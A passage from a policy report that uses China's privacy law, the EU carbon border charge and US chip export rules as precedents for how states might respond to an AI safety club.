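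Article 42 lets the CAC blacklist foreign organisations that violate Chinese citizens' data rights or harm national security. Under Article 43, if a country adopts "discriminatory prohibitions, limitations or other similar measures" against China on data protection, China may take "reciprocal measures". DigiChina first translated the word as "retaliatory" and corrected it two days later. Even with the milder word, the Chinese government decides both what counts as discrimination and how to respond. Nordhaus's climate club depended on outsiders not retaliating, but China wrote a power to retaliate into a law it had modelled on Europe's.

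### The Brussels effect and its conditions

The usual explanation for the spread of European rules is the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in 2012. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide, and de jure when foreign governments copy those rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows EU rules has reason to want the same rules at home.

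Bradford's 2020 book sets out five conditions for the de facto Brussels Effect. The regulator must control a large market, have the capacity to enforce its rules, and choose strict ones. The rules must also cover something that can't easily move elsewhere. Consumers meet this condition because a company that wants European users has to follow the rules protecting them. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to run different versions for different markets.

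The last condition does not hold for ByteDance, one of China's best-known internet companies. It runs TikTok abroad and a separate app, Douyin, in China, so it can follow European rules on TikTok without changing Douyin. Foreign platforms also had little reason to lobby Beijing, since Google and Facebook had already left the Chinese market.

Bradford gives three reasons why a government might copy the GDPR. It may want data to flow freely from the EU, its international companies may already comply, or it may consider the GDPR the best available standard. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that criticises EU regulation, stresses market access. It cites a study that found strong signs that European privacy standards were spreading as governments tried to keep market access and political favour. This may well be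 true of countries that could expect something in return.

Li and Chen argue that market access explains little about China's privacy law. China exports few digital services to the EU, and their 2020 investment agreement dealt mainly with manufacturing. Neither side had seriously discussed letting personal data flow freely to China, and Chinese state surveillance made the idea unrealistic. China therefore had much less to gain from the law than from pricing carbon, which directly reduces the EU's border charge on Chinese exports.

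What China left out of the PIPL supports their argument. China copied the GDPR's duties for companies but largely omitted the features that European courts examine most closely, such as limits on official access to data and independent oversight. A government trying to win European trust would have copied those features too.

### Scandals, platforms and scholars

Chinese citizens had their own reasons to want a privacy law. Criminals used stolen personal data for telephone fraud, and in 2016 an 18-year-old student, Xu Yuyu, died after swindlers who had her details took the money for her university fees. The government had already made it a crime to sell personal data, and for a time prosecutions were the most common way of enforcing data protection. In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2023), the legal scholar Mark Jia argues that China's leaders used privacy law to present themselves as protectors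 against companies, criminals and local officials. That image could also soften criticism of the central government's own surveillance.

The law also suited a government that was tightening its control of technology companies. Article 24 forbids unreasonable price differences based on personal data, and Article 58 requires large platforms to set up a supervisory body with mostly outside members. In July 2021, weeks before the law passed, the CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, which had just listed its shares in New York. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, partly under the PIPL. Mondaq's *China Cross-border Data Transfer* describes draft CAC rules of August 2026 that would require any company with data on more than 10 million people to set up a supervision committee of at least seven members, two-thirds of them outsiders.

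The drafting history explains why the text looks so European, which neither motive does. Legal scholars often write early drafts of Chinese bills and draw on the foreign law they study. In 2005 a State Council office commissioned a draft from a team under Professor Zhou Hanhua. The draft followed the EU's 1995 data protection directive in several respects, more than a decade before the GDPR applied. A 2017 draft had much stronger individual rights, which Li and Chen attribute to the GDPR. Zhang and Ge wrote another draft, *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2019), at Renmin University with national research funding, as a reference for legislators. China also had a detailed national standard on consent and data use, which took effect in May 2018, the same month as the GDPR, and is translated in DigiChina's *China’s Personal Information Security Specification* (2019).

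Li and Chen call this process a "gravity assist", after the way a spacecraft uses a planet's gravity to pick up speed on its way somewhere else. China had been trying to write a privacy law since the early 2000s, and the GDPR, a mature and respected text, helped it finish. China remained free to pursue its own goal, which they identify as "cyber sovereignty", meaning state control over the country's networks and data.

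Their study comes closest to separating the causes, but the public sees little of how China makes laws, so they had to assemble scattered evidence and infer motives from texts and timing. With only one country, they also cannot measure how much each cause contributed. Their case against market access as a motive is fairly strong because the possible gains were so small, and borrowing by scholars explains the wording well. The evidence is weakest on why the leadership finally acted in 2020 and 2021, because the government would have wanted a law that was strict on companies and lenient on the state whether it was responding to scandals or disciplining its platforms.

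### What convergence did and did not buy

The PIPL had been in force for more than three years when the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok's lead EU regulator, fined the company €530 million. TikTok told the regulator that it kept European users' data outside China, but staff in China could open the data remotely, which counts as a transfer. Of the fine, €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for failing to inform users about them. The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), a law firm's note, the decision was the first to penalise transfers to China under the GDPR. Shortly before the decision, TikTok admitted that it had stored some European data on servers in China.

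Under the GDPR, a company in TikTok's position must show that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. TikTok's own legal assessment identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differ materially from EU standards. The PIPL's resemblance to the GDPR did not solve this problem, because Chinese authorities might get access to the data under those other laws.

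TikTok appealed and obtained a stay on the orders. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, but sent the question of corrective orders back to the regulator, according to Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*. The regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's programme of privacy safeguards for European data, did not justify a different order. At the end of June, The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported that the regulator was reconsidering the ban.

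The High Court also held that the regulator did not have to examine Chinese law itself, since a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough to establish a breach. The court therefore did not decide whether stronger technical safeguards could make the transfers lawful. If they could, TikTok could comply without China changing its security laws. An AI safety club might similarly accept technical evidence from a Chinese company without trusting the Chinese government.

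The Irish regulator also penalises American companies. Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* lists €530.77 million in fines for 2025, nearly all of it from TikTok's penalty. In September 2026, however, the regulator fined Google €403 million over location data, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*. Transfers to China remain a concern. Buza and Giardini (2026) record in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that the regulator began investigating the fashion retailer Shein over such transfers in April 2026.

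Meanwhile, China relaxed its data transfer rules. From 2022 a company had needed a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to export data on more than 100,000 people. In March 2024 the CAC raised this threshold to a million for non-sensitive data, and exempted small exports and transfers needed for contracts, personnel management or emergencies. Foreign companies had been struggling with the old rules, and Volkswagen's China chief had asked Premier Li Qiang for clarity in 2023. The new rules applied to transfers to any country, so they were not a concession the EU had earned through a shared standard.

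Chinese regulators then enforced the remaining rules more actively. In September 2025 they penalised Dior's Shanghai company, which had sent customer data to Paris without a valid transfer mechanism or separate consent, and in 2026 they fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq.

Within five months in 2025, an Irish regulator punished a Chinese-owned company for sending data to China, and Chinese regulators punished a French-owned company for sending data to France. The two laws had similar requirements, and enforcing each made it harder to move data between China and Europe. Supporters of clubs could point out that China's rules had converged on Europe's, while critics could point out that a rule restricting dealings with foreigners can weaken ties between blocs when both sides adopt it.

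Negotiations have not removed these barriers. In August 2024 the EU and China opened talks on data flows, but these concerned non-personal data, such as industrial records, that European companies wanted to take out of China. The two sides launched a wider trade and investment mechanism in June 2026. *China, EU launch trade and investment consultation mechanism* (Chi and Tao, 2026) lists four workstreams, none of them on data flows: trade balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization.

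Convergence with the GDPR gave China's drafters a tested text to work from and gave Chinese users rights they can enforce against companies. International businesses can probably reuse some of their European compliance work in China, because many of the concepts match. None of these benefits required the EU to open its market further.

### Similar wording and shared practice

In ordinary commercial cases, similar legal wording can lead to similar rulings. A court in Guangzhou and the EU's Court of Justice have both concluded that a vehicle registration number is not, in principle, personal data. Li and Chen report that the Chinese court considered how hard it would be in practice to identify someone from the number, while the European court asked whether identification was reasonably likely.

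Chinese and European privacy law differ much more when the state itself wants the data. Before China passed the PIPL, Bradford warned that a country could adopt a European-style law on paper without adopting European principles, citing China's use of data for social control. Li and Chen expect the two systems to move further apart as China pursues cyber sovereignty.

Europe's model is changing too. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows the amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Decarolis (2026) argues in *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data* that Beijing is promoting a model built around industrial strategy and national security while the EU tries to simplify its rules. Beijing now hosts a World Data Organization, which SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global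 AI Cooperation* describes as the data counterpart to the new AI organisation in Shanghai. A country that builds its own system from a rival's rules may later offer that system to others as an alternative.

China might respond to an AI safety club as it did to the GDPR, adopting the club's definitions, testing duties and fines and enforcing them seriously against its companies, while exempting its military and security services. Commercial AI would probably become safer, but club members could not rely on Chinese test results unless they could check them. Article 12 of the PIPL commits China to promoting mutual recognition of data protection rules with other countries, but almost five years after the law took effect, China has no such arrangement with the EU.

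## How China, India, Brazil and South Africa answered the EU's carbon border charge

Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), importers pay for the carbon dioxide that factories abroad emitted in making their goods, and they pay less if the factories have already paid a carbon price at home. Copying Europe's carbon price therefore brings a more definite reward than copying the GDPR, which gained China no easier access to European data. Since January 2026 the charge has applied to cement, fertilisers, electricity, hydrogen, aluminium, and iron and steel.

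Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which negotiate together at UN climate talks as the BASIC group, all objected to the EU's carbon border charge as unfair, but the EU went ahead with it. All four have carbon-pricing laws or schemes of their own, and China now co-chairs an international group on carbon markets with the EU.

### How the charge works

The EU makes its own heavy industry hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies might move production abroad to avoid this cost, or lose sales to foreign rivals that don't pay it, and either way emissions would rise elsewhere, which economists call carbon leakage. CBAM is meant to prevent this by making importers buy a certificate for each tonne emitted in producing their goods. According to *The New Carbon Order*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, a certificate for the first quarter of 2026 cost €75.36.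 From 2027 the price will follow the weekly average at the EU's allowance auctions.

Under the basic formula in Zero Carbon Analytics' *Pragmatism vs principle* (2025), an importer owes, for each tonne of emissions, the EU carbon price minus the carbon price paid in the exporting country. Suppose a European company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel, made with emissions of two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. At an EU price of €75.36, the importer owes €150,720 for the 2,000 tonnes emitted. If the steelmaker has already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts €20,000 and owes €130,720. The total carbon cost is the same in both cases, but in the second the exporting country's government collects €20,000 of it. If the home price matched the EU's, the EU would collect nothing.

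This is what importers will pay once the charge applies in full. At first they pay for only part of the emissions, because EU producers still get some of their allowances free and the EU is phasing in CBAM as it withdraws those free allowances.

The EU deducts only a carbon price that the producer has "effectively paid." Fischer and Mehling (2026), in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*, explain that free allowances and rebates reduce the deduction. If the steelmaker in the example received 90 percent of its allowances free, it paid €10 on only 200 tonnes. The deduction shrinks to €2,000, and the importer owes €148,720. The EU therefore won't credit a high carbon price if the government refunds the money to producers.

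Draft rules that the European Commission circulated in May 2026 would also require a foreign carbon price to bind every company in the sector. Without this requirement, a country could price only the carbon in its exports to the EU, which are usually between 1 and 6 percent of what foreign producers in these industries make. The draft does not fully prevent this kind of selective pricing. Fischer and Mehling point out that a government could set a high price for everyone, then give free allowances only to factories that sell at home. Exporters would get the full deduction, while the other factories would pay very little on average.

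CBAM has no members, and unlike the flat tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, its charge depends on the emissions from each product. A country can respond partially and get a partial reduction in the charge. If it does nothing, its companies can still sell to Europe, but their goods are subject to the charge.

### Four kinds of response

*Safeguarding the EU's CBAM to strengthen global partnerships* (Pander Maat, Belton and Leturcq, 2026) sorts trading partners' reactions into four types. It is a briefing for E3G, a climate think tank that supports the charge.

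Emulation means adopting or strengthening a domestic carbon price to keep the revenue and access to the EU market. Constructive cooperation means working with the EU on technical matters such as measuring emissions, as Ukraine has done in negotiating recognition of its carbon price. Circumvention means seeking an exemption or looking for other customers. Mozambique, which sends 75 percent of its affected exports to the EU, is considering markets in South Asia and the Middle East. Direct opposition means campaigning against the charge in international bodies or challenging it legally.

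| Country | E3G category | Protest | Carbon pricing at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Emulation | Strong criticism at the UN climate summits of 2023 and 2024, milder as host in 2025 | 2024 law creating a carbon market, due to open around 2030 |
| India | Emulation and circumvention | Threat of a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Carbon Credit Trading Scheme, with prices far below the EU's |
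| China | Direct opposition | Critical statements at the G20, the WTO and UN climate talks | National market covering power, steel, cement and aluminium |
| South Africa | Direct opposition | Threat of a WTO complaint, and criticism through BRICS and BASIC | Carbon tax since 2019, with tax-free allowances |

None of the four appears under constructive cooperation, although India's trade agreement with the EU and China's work on carbon markets both seem to qualify. The paper acknowledges that some countries belong in several categories. The placements also depend on different kinds of evidence. Brazil counts as an emulator because of a law that has yet to produce a working market. China runs the world's largest carbon market and would be the leading emulator of the four if the only test were what each country had built, but it counts as an opponent because of its diplomacy.

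### The protests

China objected as soon as the EU proposed the charge in 2019, when a vice environment minister called it "unilateralist and protectionist". President Xi Jinping warned in 2021 that climate action should not be an excuse for trade barriers. In January 2026, the month the charge took effect, China's commerce ministry was still calling it protectionist.

The BASIC countries took the dispute into the UN climate negotiations. At the 2023 summit they asked to add their concerns about unilateral climate-related trade measures to the agenda, and at the 2024 summit China led the opposition to the EU's charge. In joint statements, the group has said the charge undermines climate equity and that the EU should allow exemptions and return part of the revenue to developing countries.

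The four countries also belong to BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes Russia. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reported in August that BRICS environment ministers meeting in New Delhi opposed "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist measures" and named carbon border charges as an example. The group acted as a bloc on trade, at least in its rhetoric.

Of these critics, only Russia has filed a formal WTO complaint against CBAM, in May 2025. India and South Africa have threatened to follow. China has complained repeatedly in WTO meetings but has not brought a case. Pander Maat and colleagues worry a good deal about the diplomatic damage from the charge, but think it may not yet have undermined any of the EU's key trading relationships.

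### What the four countries did at home

China's national emissions trading system, partly modelled on the EU's, started with power stations and now includes steel, cement and aluminium. Global Times' *China’s cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026) cites an official figure from October 2026 that puts the market's coverage at about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 65 percent of the country's emissions. The government plans to add chemicals, paper, aviation and several other industries.

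China's emissions trading system is still lenient. Companies get most of their allowances free, and their targets limit emissions per unit of output, so a factory that produces more may emit more. Under the EU's rules on free allowances, Chinese exporters would get only a small deduction from the border charge. China plans to move to absolute caps and paid allowances by 2030, which would bring its system much closer to Europe's.

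Chinese local governments are also helping companies measure their emissions. CSIS counted 30 announced provincial-level carbon-accounting platforms, but could confirm only seven in operation in April 2026. Most of the others were in planning or pilot stages. The platforms mainly help companies calculate the carbon footprint of individual products, understand foreign standards and get certificates. Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shanghai, which are rich and have many exporters, were among the first to set them up.

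India established its Carbon Credit Trading Scheme in 2024, initially for nine sectors, including some that CBAM covers. During trade talks, it also asked the EU to exempt small companies, but the EU refused. Instead, the January 2026 trade agreement has an annex on CBAM, under which the EU will deduct India's carbon price from the charge and the two sides will cooperate on carbon pricing. The deduction is worth little for now because India's carbon price is low. Under the agreement, either side can also call an urgent meeting about measures that obstruct trade.

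The EU also promised India that no other trading partner would get better treatment under CBAM. In August 2025, the EU had told the United States that it would work on "additional flexibilities" in applying the charge. If it now gave American steel easier terms, it would have to offer the same to India.

Pander Maat and colleagues say that the agreement includes a €500 billion fund for India's industrial transformation, but they probably meant €500 million. The European Commission's studies project CBAM revenue of about $1.5 billion a year from 2028, so a €500 billion fund would equal more than 300 years of that revenue.

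Brazil passed its carbon-market law at the end of 2024. According to Zero Carbon Analytics, one purpose was to reduce the trade barriers that charges like CBAM might create. The market will not operate until around 2030, so Brazilian exporters can't yet claim any deduction for it.

South Africa's carbon tax took effect in 2019, the year the EU first proposed CBAM, so the charge can hardly have caused it. The tax includes a basic tax-free allowance, and companies can use carbon credits to reduce their bills further. Under the EU's draft rules, tax-free allowances do not count as a price paid. The EU may therefore credit South African exporters for only part of a tax their country adopted on its own, which makes their government's hostility easier to understand.

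### How much CBAM caused

There is reasonably good evidence that CBAM has encouraged carbon pricing in some countries. Fischer and Mehling report that the number of carbon taxes and markets outside the EU rose from 32 to 57 between 2019, when the charge was announced, and August 2025. Governments were also making climate pledges for other reasons in those years, so the rise alone is weak evidence. More persuasively, they cite research finding that countries whose trade was more exposed to CBAM were significantly more likely to announce or adopt carbon pricing. Officials in Indonesia and Morocco have also named the charge as a reason for their reforms, but such statements are weaker evidence than the pattern across countries because politicians sometimes blame the EU for a tax they wanted anyway.

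Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research modelled how much these responses could affect emissions, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. They found that a European carbon price of $100 a tonne would cut the EU's own emissions by 505 million tonnes a year. Emissions elsewhere would rise, partly because production would move and partly because lower European demand would make fossil fuels cheaper. This leakage would offset 40 percent of the EU's cut, leaving a global cut of 305 million tonnes. Adding CBAM would reduce leakage to 15 percent and increase the global cut to 399 million tonnes. If major trading partners then introduced carbon prices of their own, the global cut would reach 691 million tonnes.

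The last step is a 73 percent increase over the EU's policy with CBAM. Down To Earth describes the 73 percent as an increase over EU climate policy alone, but the increase over that policy's 305 million tonnes would be about 127 percent.

The model predicts that the trading partners to respond would be Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but none of the BASIC countries. China would gain from joining only if the carbon price stayed below $20 a tonne. This fits China's actual policy fairly well, since a carbon market with mostly free allowances costs its industry little. The $20 threshold also suggests that the incentive is too weak to bring China up to the European price.

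Rocchi, writing in Resources magazine about a different model, estimates that CBAM would lower global emissions by less than 0.2 percent by 2040 if other countries did not change their policies. Nearly all the climate benefit would have to come from policies that CBAM prompts abroad.

There is a strong case that CBAM was not the main reason China expanded its carbon market. The goods CBAM covers made up only 0.8 percent of China's exports to the EU in 2025. One estimate puts the cost to China at $1.4 billion, about 0.3 percent of the value of all its exports to the EU. Xi had already promised in 2020 that China's emissions would peak before 2030, and expanding the carbon market serves that goal whatever the EU does. The expansion to steel, cement and aluminium matches industries CBAM covers, but these are also obvious choices for any government that wants to cut industrial emissions.

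However, Chinese officials may be responding to how far CBAM could expand. The EU plans to extend it in 2028 to about 180 more products made largely of steel or aluminium, including machine parts and household appliances. As early as 2021, a research centre under China's State Council estimated that a charge on all Chinese exports could cost up to 0.64 percent of GDP and put 2.3 million manufacturing jobs at risk. Such a broad charge is unlikely, but the estimate shows that the government was considering the effects of a charge on far more than 0.8 percent of exports.

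The carbon-accounting platforms are the clearest sign of European influence. A national carbon market requires emissions data for each factory, but exporters to the EU need a figure for each product, which most of the platforms provide. All the platforms in operation were launched after the EU adopted the charge. Some Chinese experts interviewed by CSIS also credited CBAM with the expansion of the national market, though interviews can't show what China would have done without it. CBAM probably had more effect on when China acted and how much attention it gave to measuring emissions than on its decision to price carbon.

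India has more at stake. Iron and steel account for about 90 percent of its exports covered by CBAM. A case study from the UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC (2026), models border charges in the EU, the United States, Japan and other rich markets. It suggests that India's economy suffers in every scenario, but most when India is the last affected country to act. Rocchi finds a similar effect between India and China. If China prices carbon and India does not, India loses the advantage over China that it would otherwise have gained in the European market. Supporters of AI clubs expect similar pressure on states that stay outside, and in this case it operates between China and India even though both publicly reject the charge.

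Revenue is a further incentive to price carbon at home. Zero Carbon Analytics cites modelling in which a domestic carbon price at half the EU's level would let India keep €676 million a year, China €506 million and Brazil €143 million. These figures look high beside the projection of $1.5 billion a year from all countries, but once the EU has imposed the charge, an exporting country can often collect part of it without making its exports to Europe more expensive.

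Some researchers doubt that CBAM is fair or does much for the climate. Studies by the Centre for Science and Environment and the African Climate Foundation, cited by Down To Earth, criticise it for having little effect on global emissions and for not requiring the EU to finance cleaner industry abroad. CBAM has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries, and the European Commission has proposed using some of the revenue to support the EU's own exporters. Pander Maat and colleagues want at least 25 percent of the revenue to go to the least developed countries.

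### How China came to co-chair the Open Coalition

In 2025, as host of the COP30 climate summit in Belém, Brazil proposed linking national carbon markets under a shared cap on emissions, with help for poorer countries. The proposal led to the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which covers markets that companies are legally required to take part in. Brazil, China and the EU launched the coalition in Belém that November, and 17 countries and the EU endorsed its founding declaration.

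The EU, Brazil and China, the founding members of the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, signed its terms of reference in Florence on 7 May 2026. ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* (2026), an account by an intergovernmental forum on emissions trading, describes a more modest agenda than Brazil first proposed: measuring and verifying emissions, carbon accounting methods, and the possible use of carbon credits. Any country with a nationwide carbon tax or carbon market could join. Brazil took the chair for two years, and China and the European Commission became co-chairs.

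China explained its role in general terms. In Xinhua's *China ready to help develop OCCCM into open, inclusive cooperation platform* (2026), Chinese vice environment minister Li Gao says China wants an "open, inclusive, pragmatic and efficient platform" and is building a more internationally influential carbon market. Joining was easy for China because it already met the entry condition and did not have to raise its carbon price. China also has good reason to help write the methods for measuring emissions, since they affect how much its exporters owe under CBAM. The EU said it looked forward to working with China, particularly on measurement.

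The coalition met again in Wuhan on 14 September 2026. WRI (2026), an environmental research institute that attended as an observer, reports that the members adopted a work plan for 2026 to 2030 and rules of procedure for the secretariat. According to a Chinese news report, *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟进入实施运行阶段* (吴, 2026), they also agreed to improve emissions measurement, but only to "gradually explore" coordinating, linking and mutually recognising their carbon markets. Mutual recognition is the step that could directly lower CBAM bills.

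Brazil argued in Wuhan that charges like CBAM would become unnecessary if countries adopted similar rules (Sandy and Horta, 2026, *Mercados de carbono fragmentados desafiam liderança do Brasil*). The coalition plans no taxes or tariffs. Less than a month earlier, environment ministers from a group that includes Brazil and China had condemned CBAM in New Delhi. Both governments evidently saw no contradiction in attacking the charge while working with the EU on the systems that would reduce it.

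The coalition has 11 members, seven of which are the EU or rich Western countries. China and Brazil are also members, but the other two BASIC countries, India and South Africa, have not joined so far. South Africa's carbon tax does appear to meet the entry condition. At the Wuhan meeting, WRI called for more developing countries to join.

### A charge and a cut-off

CBAM is close to a pure safety condition, in this report's terms. The amount an importer owes depends on how a factory made the goods, and China can reduce it without changing its foreign policy or dropping a supplier. The promise to India helps keep it that way, because the EU can't exempt an ally without exempting India too. An AI safety club could likewise promise that any exemption for one state would be open to every state in the same position. Swing states have a reason to ask for this promise, because it would make it harder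 for the club's founders to favor their friends.

The case also suggests that a government's public objections are a poor guide to what it will do. China has condemned CBAM for seven years while building much of what its exporters need to comply. A joint BRICS statement against an AI club would therefore not show that the club had failed to influence its critics. Better evidence would be the rules their regulators adopt and whether those rules cost companies money. So far, China's response to CBAM has cost its companies little.

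So far the charge has not made countries choose between Europe and China, but it does redirect some trade. In Rocchi's model, the EU's imports of the most energy-intensive goods fall by about 7 percent, with less coming from China, India and Russia and more from cleaner producers such as the United States. Part of this shift reverses if China and India price carbon. Political groupings may also differ from the usual ones. CSIS warns that closer EU-China alignment could leave the United States outside a large trading bloc that adjusts for carbon.

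But CBAM doesn't block imports. A steelmaker that ignores Europe's climate policy can still sell there if its customer pays the charge, whereas a state that an AI club cuts off from advanced chips can't pay a fee to get them. The risk of exclusion pushing states toward a rival supplier is therefore much smaller under CBAM, which makes it weak evidence about clubs that cut off access altogether. It is better evidence about a milder design, in which models from countries without recognised safety rules could enter the club's markets after extra testing at the developer's expense. Recognised testing at home would reduce that expense, much as a home carbon price reduces the CBAM bill.

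Even this design would lack some of CBAM's advantages. Carbon pricing raises revenue for governments, whereas required safety tests mostly impose costs. Open-weight models, unlike steel, do not have to pass through customs. Emissions data may be commercially sensitive, but they reveal much less than the AI inspections that China has been unwilling to accept.

Something like the Open Coalition may be easier to set up for AI. Its members have different carbon prices and disagree about border charges, but they have agreed to work on measuring emissions. The United States and China could similarly work on methods for testing models while disagreeing about who should get chips. China joined the coalition without the EU having to suspend CBAM, so an AI club might not have to drop its conditions before China would join. But China already had a large carbon market when it became a co-chair, and its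 exporters stood to gain from common methods. Chinese AI developers would have a comparable reason to take part only if passing the tests could benefit them.

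## American chip export rules and the conditions attached to them since 2025

The United States already decides which countries can buy the chips that frontier models need, so its export rules are the nearest real example of an AI club's entry terms. The Biden administration wrote the most complete set of these rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last full week in office in January 2025. Because the Trump administration never enforced it, the rule is evidence about the terms a US-led club might set and how other states would receive them, but not about their effects.

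Since then, American officials have mostly set conditions deal by deal. The United Arab Emirates got chips without needing licences after fighting alongside the United States, China got permission to apply for an older chip, and Malaysia became one of five countries that need new licences.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, justified its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) with reasons a safety club might also give. BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

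The rule divided the world into three groups, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import advanced chips without limit. For Macau and 23 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, BIS would refuse licences by default. Every other country faced a cap on its imports. BIS selected the allies for their safeguards against smuggling and their shared security and foreign policy interests. But the legal text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists them by name and sets no criteria for other countries to join them.

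The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) from 2025 to 2027. TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave security assurances. Each buyer could also import up to about 1,700 H100s a year that did not count toward the cap.

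A company could avoid the country cap by becoming a "validated end user". A national validated end user could install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100 chips in a country by 2027. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), written by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed for its clients, puts this at more than six times the cap for an entire country such as India, Israel, Poland or the UAE.

Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could get universal status, which covered data centres in many countries at once. They could place at most 25 percent of their computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. It would therefore have been easier for Malaysia to host a very large data centre owned by Microsoft than one owned by a Malaysian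 company.

The rule also covered the unpublished weights of closed models. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, puts the threshold at 10^26 training operations. BIS would by default refuse exports of these weights to companies from outside the allied group. The rule exempted published weights, as well as any closed model trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best published model. Better Chinese open-weight models would therefore have exempted more closed models from the American controls.

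Companies could still sell access to a controlled model over the internet, an arrangement that resembled O'Keefe's advice to give club members nothing they could keep after defecting. But a June 2026 order barred foreigners from two American models.

### Which conditions a non-allied state could meet

The validated-user guidelines come closest to a club's rulebook. The table sorts their main requirements, together with the rules on who could apply.

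| Requirement | Kind | Could a company from a middle-group country meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres that meet a strict US federal security standard, with a yearly outside audit | Safety | Yes, at a cost, using auditors accredited by the US government |
| Chip counts twice a year, five years of records, and American audits | Safety | Yes, if its government let the inspectors in |
| No use of the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression | Safety | Often, though perhaps not a company close to an authoritarian government |
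| No dependence on Chinese AI chips, advanced Chinese network equipment, or suppliers on a US telecoms blacklist | Alliance, with a security reason | Yes, by dropping the suppliers |
| No significant Chinese influence over the company, and no former Chinese officials or soldiers with unescorted access to the data centre | Alliance, with a security reason | Yes, by turning away investors and staff |
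| An agreement between its government and the United States | Alliance | Only if Washington agreed |
| Headquarters in an allied country, for universal status or for storing controlled weights | Alliance | No |

A company in India could have paid to meet the security standards, but BIS would still not have let it store controlled model weights, even in a facility that met every requirement for protecting them. The rule excluded data centres in China and other embargoed countries however secure they were.

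The safety conditions in the guidelines were meant to keep chips and model weights from thieves and smugglers. None of the guidelines required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to license its developer. Trager and colleagues' proposed certification scheme would examine how each country regulates its own AI developers, so a club that adopted only the American conditions would leave out much of what its supporters want.

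### The objections and the withdrawal

The allied list included ten of the EU's 27 members. Poland, Portugal, Greece and 14 others were in the middle group, although most of them belong to NATO. The rule divided the EU's single market, because a German buyer using the allied exemption had to promise not to pass its chips to companies outside the allied group, including those in Poland. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested, and an Indian semiconductor association warned that the caps could eventually hold back large data centres.

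Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Oracle predicted that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Both companies wanted to sell more chips or cloud services, which is a reason to discount their claims somewhat. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the rule's security standards for data centres but wanted the government to drop the caps on middle-group countries because he thought the caps would push those countries toward China. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule but wanted changes, including more chips for middle-group countries with strong security.

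BIS announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last reason resembles what critics of AI safety clubs predict, because the rule ranked friendly states and offended countries that had not failed any safety test.

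Washington still cared who supplied other countries after the withdrawal. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Commerce issued guidance the same day against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world. The department argued that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without permission. A country could now buy from Nvidia without a cap, but a company there that chose Huawei instead risked breaking American law.

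### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Under the program, groups of companies offer packages that include chips, data systems, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, foreign companies can take part unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. A proposal is stronger if it targets a market that is choosing between American and Chinese technology.

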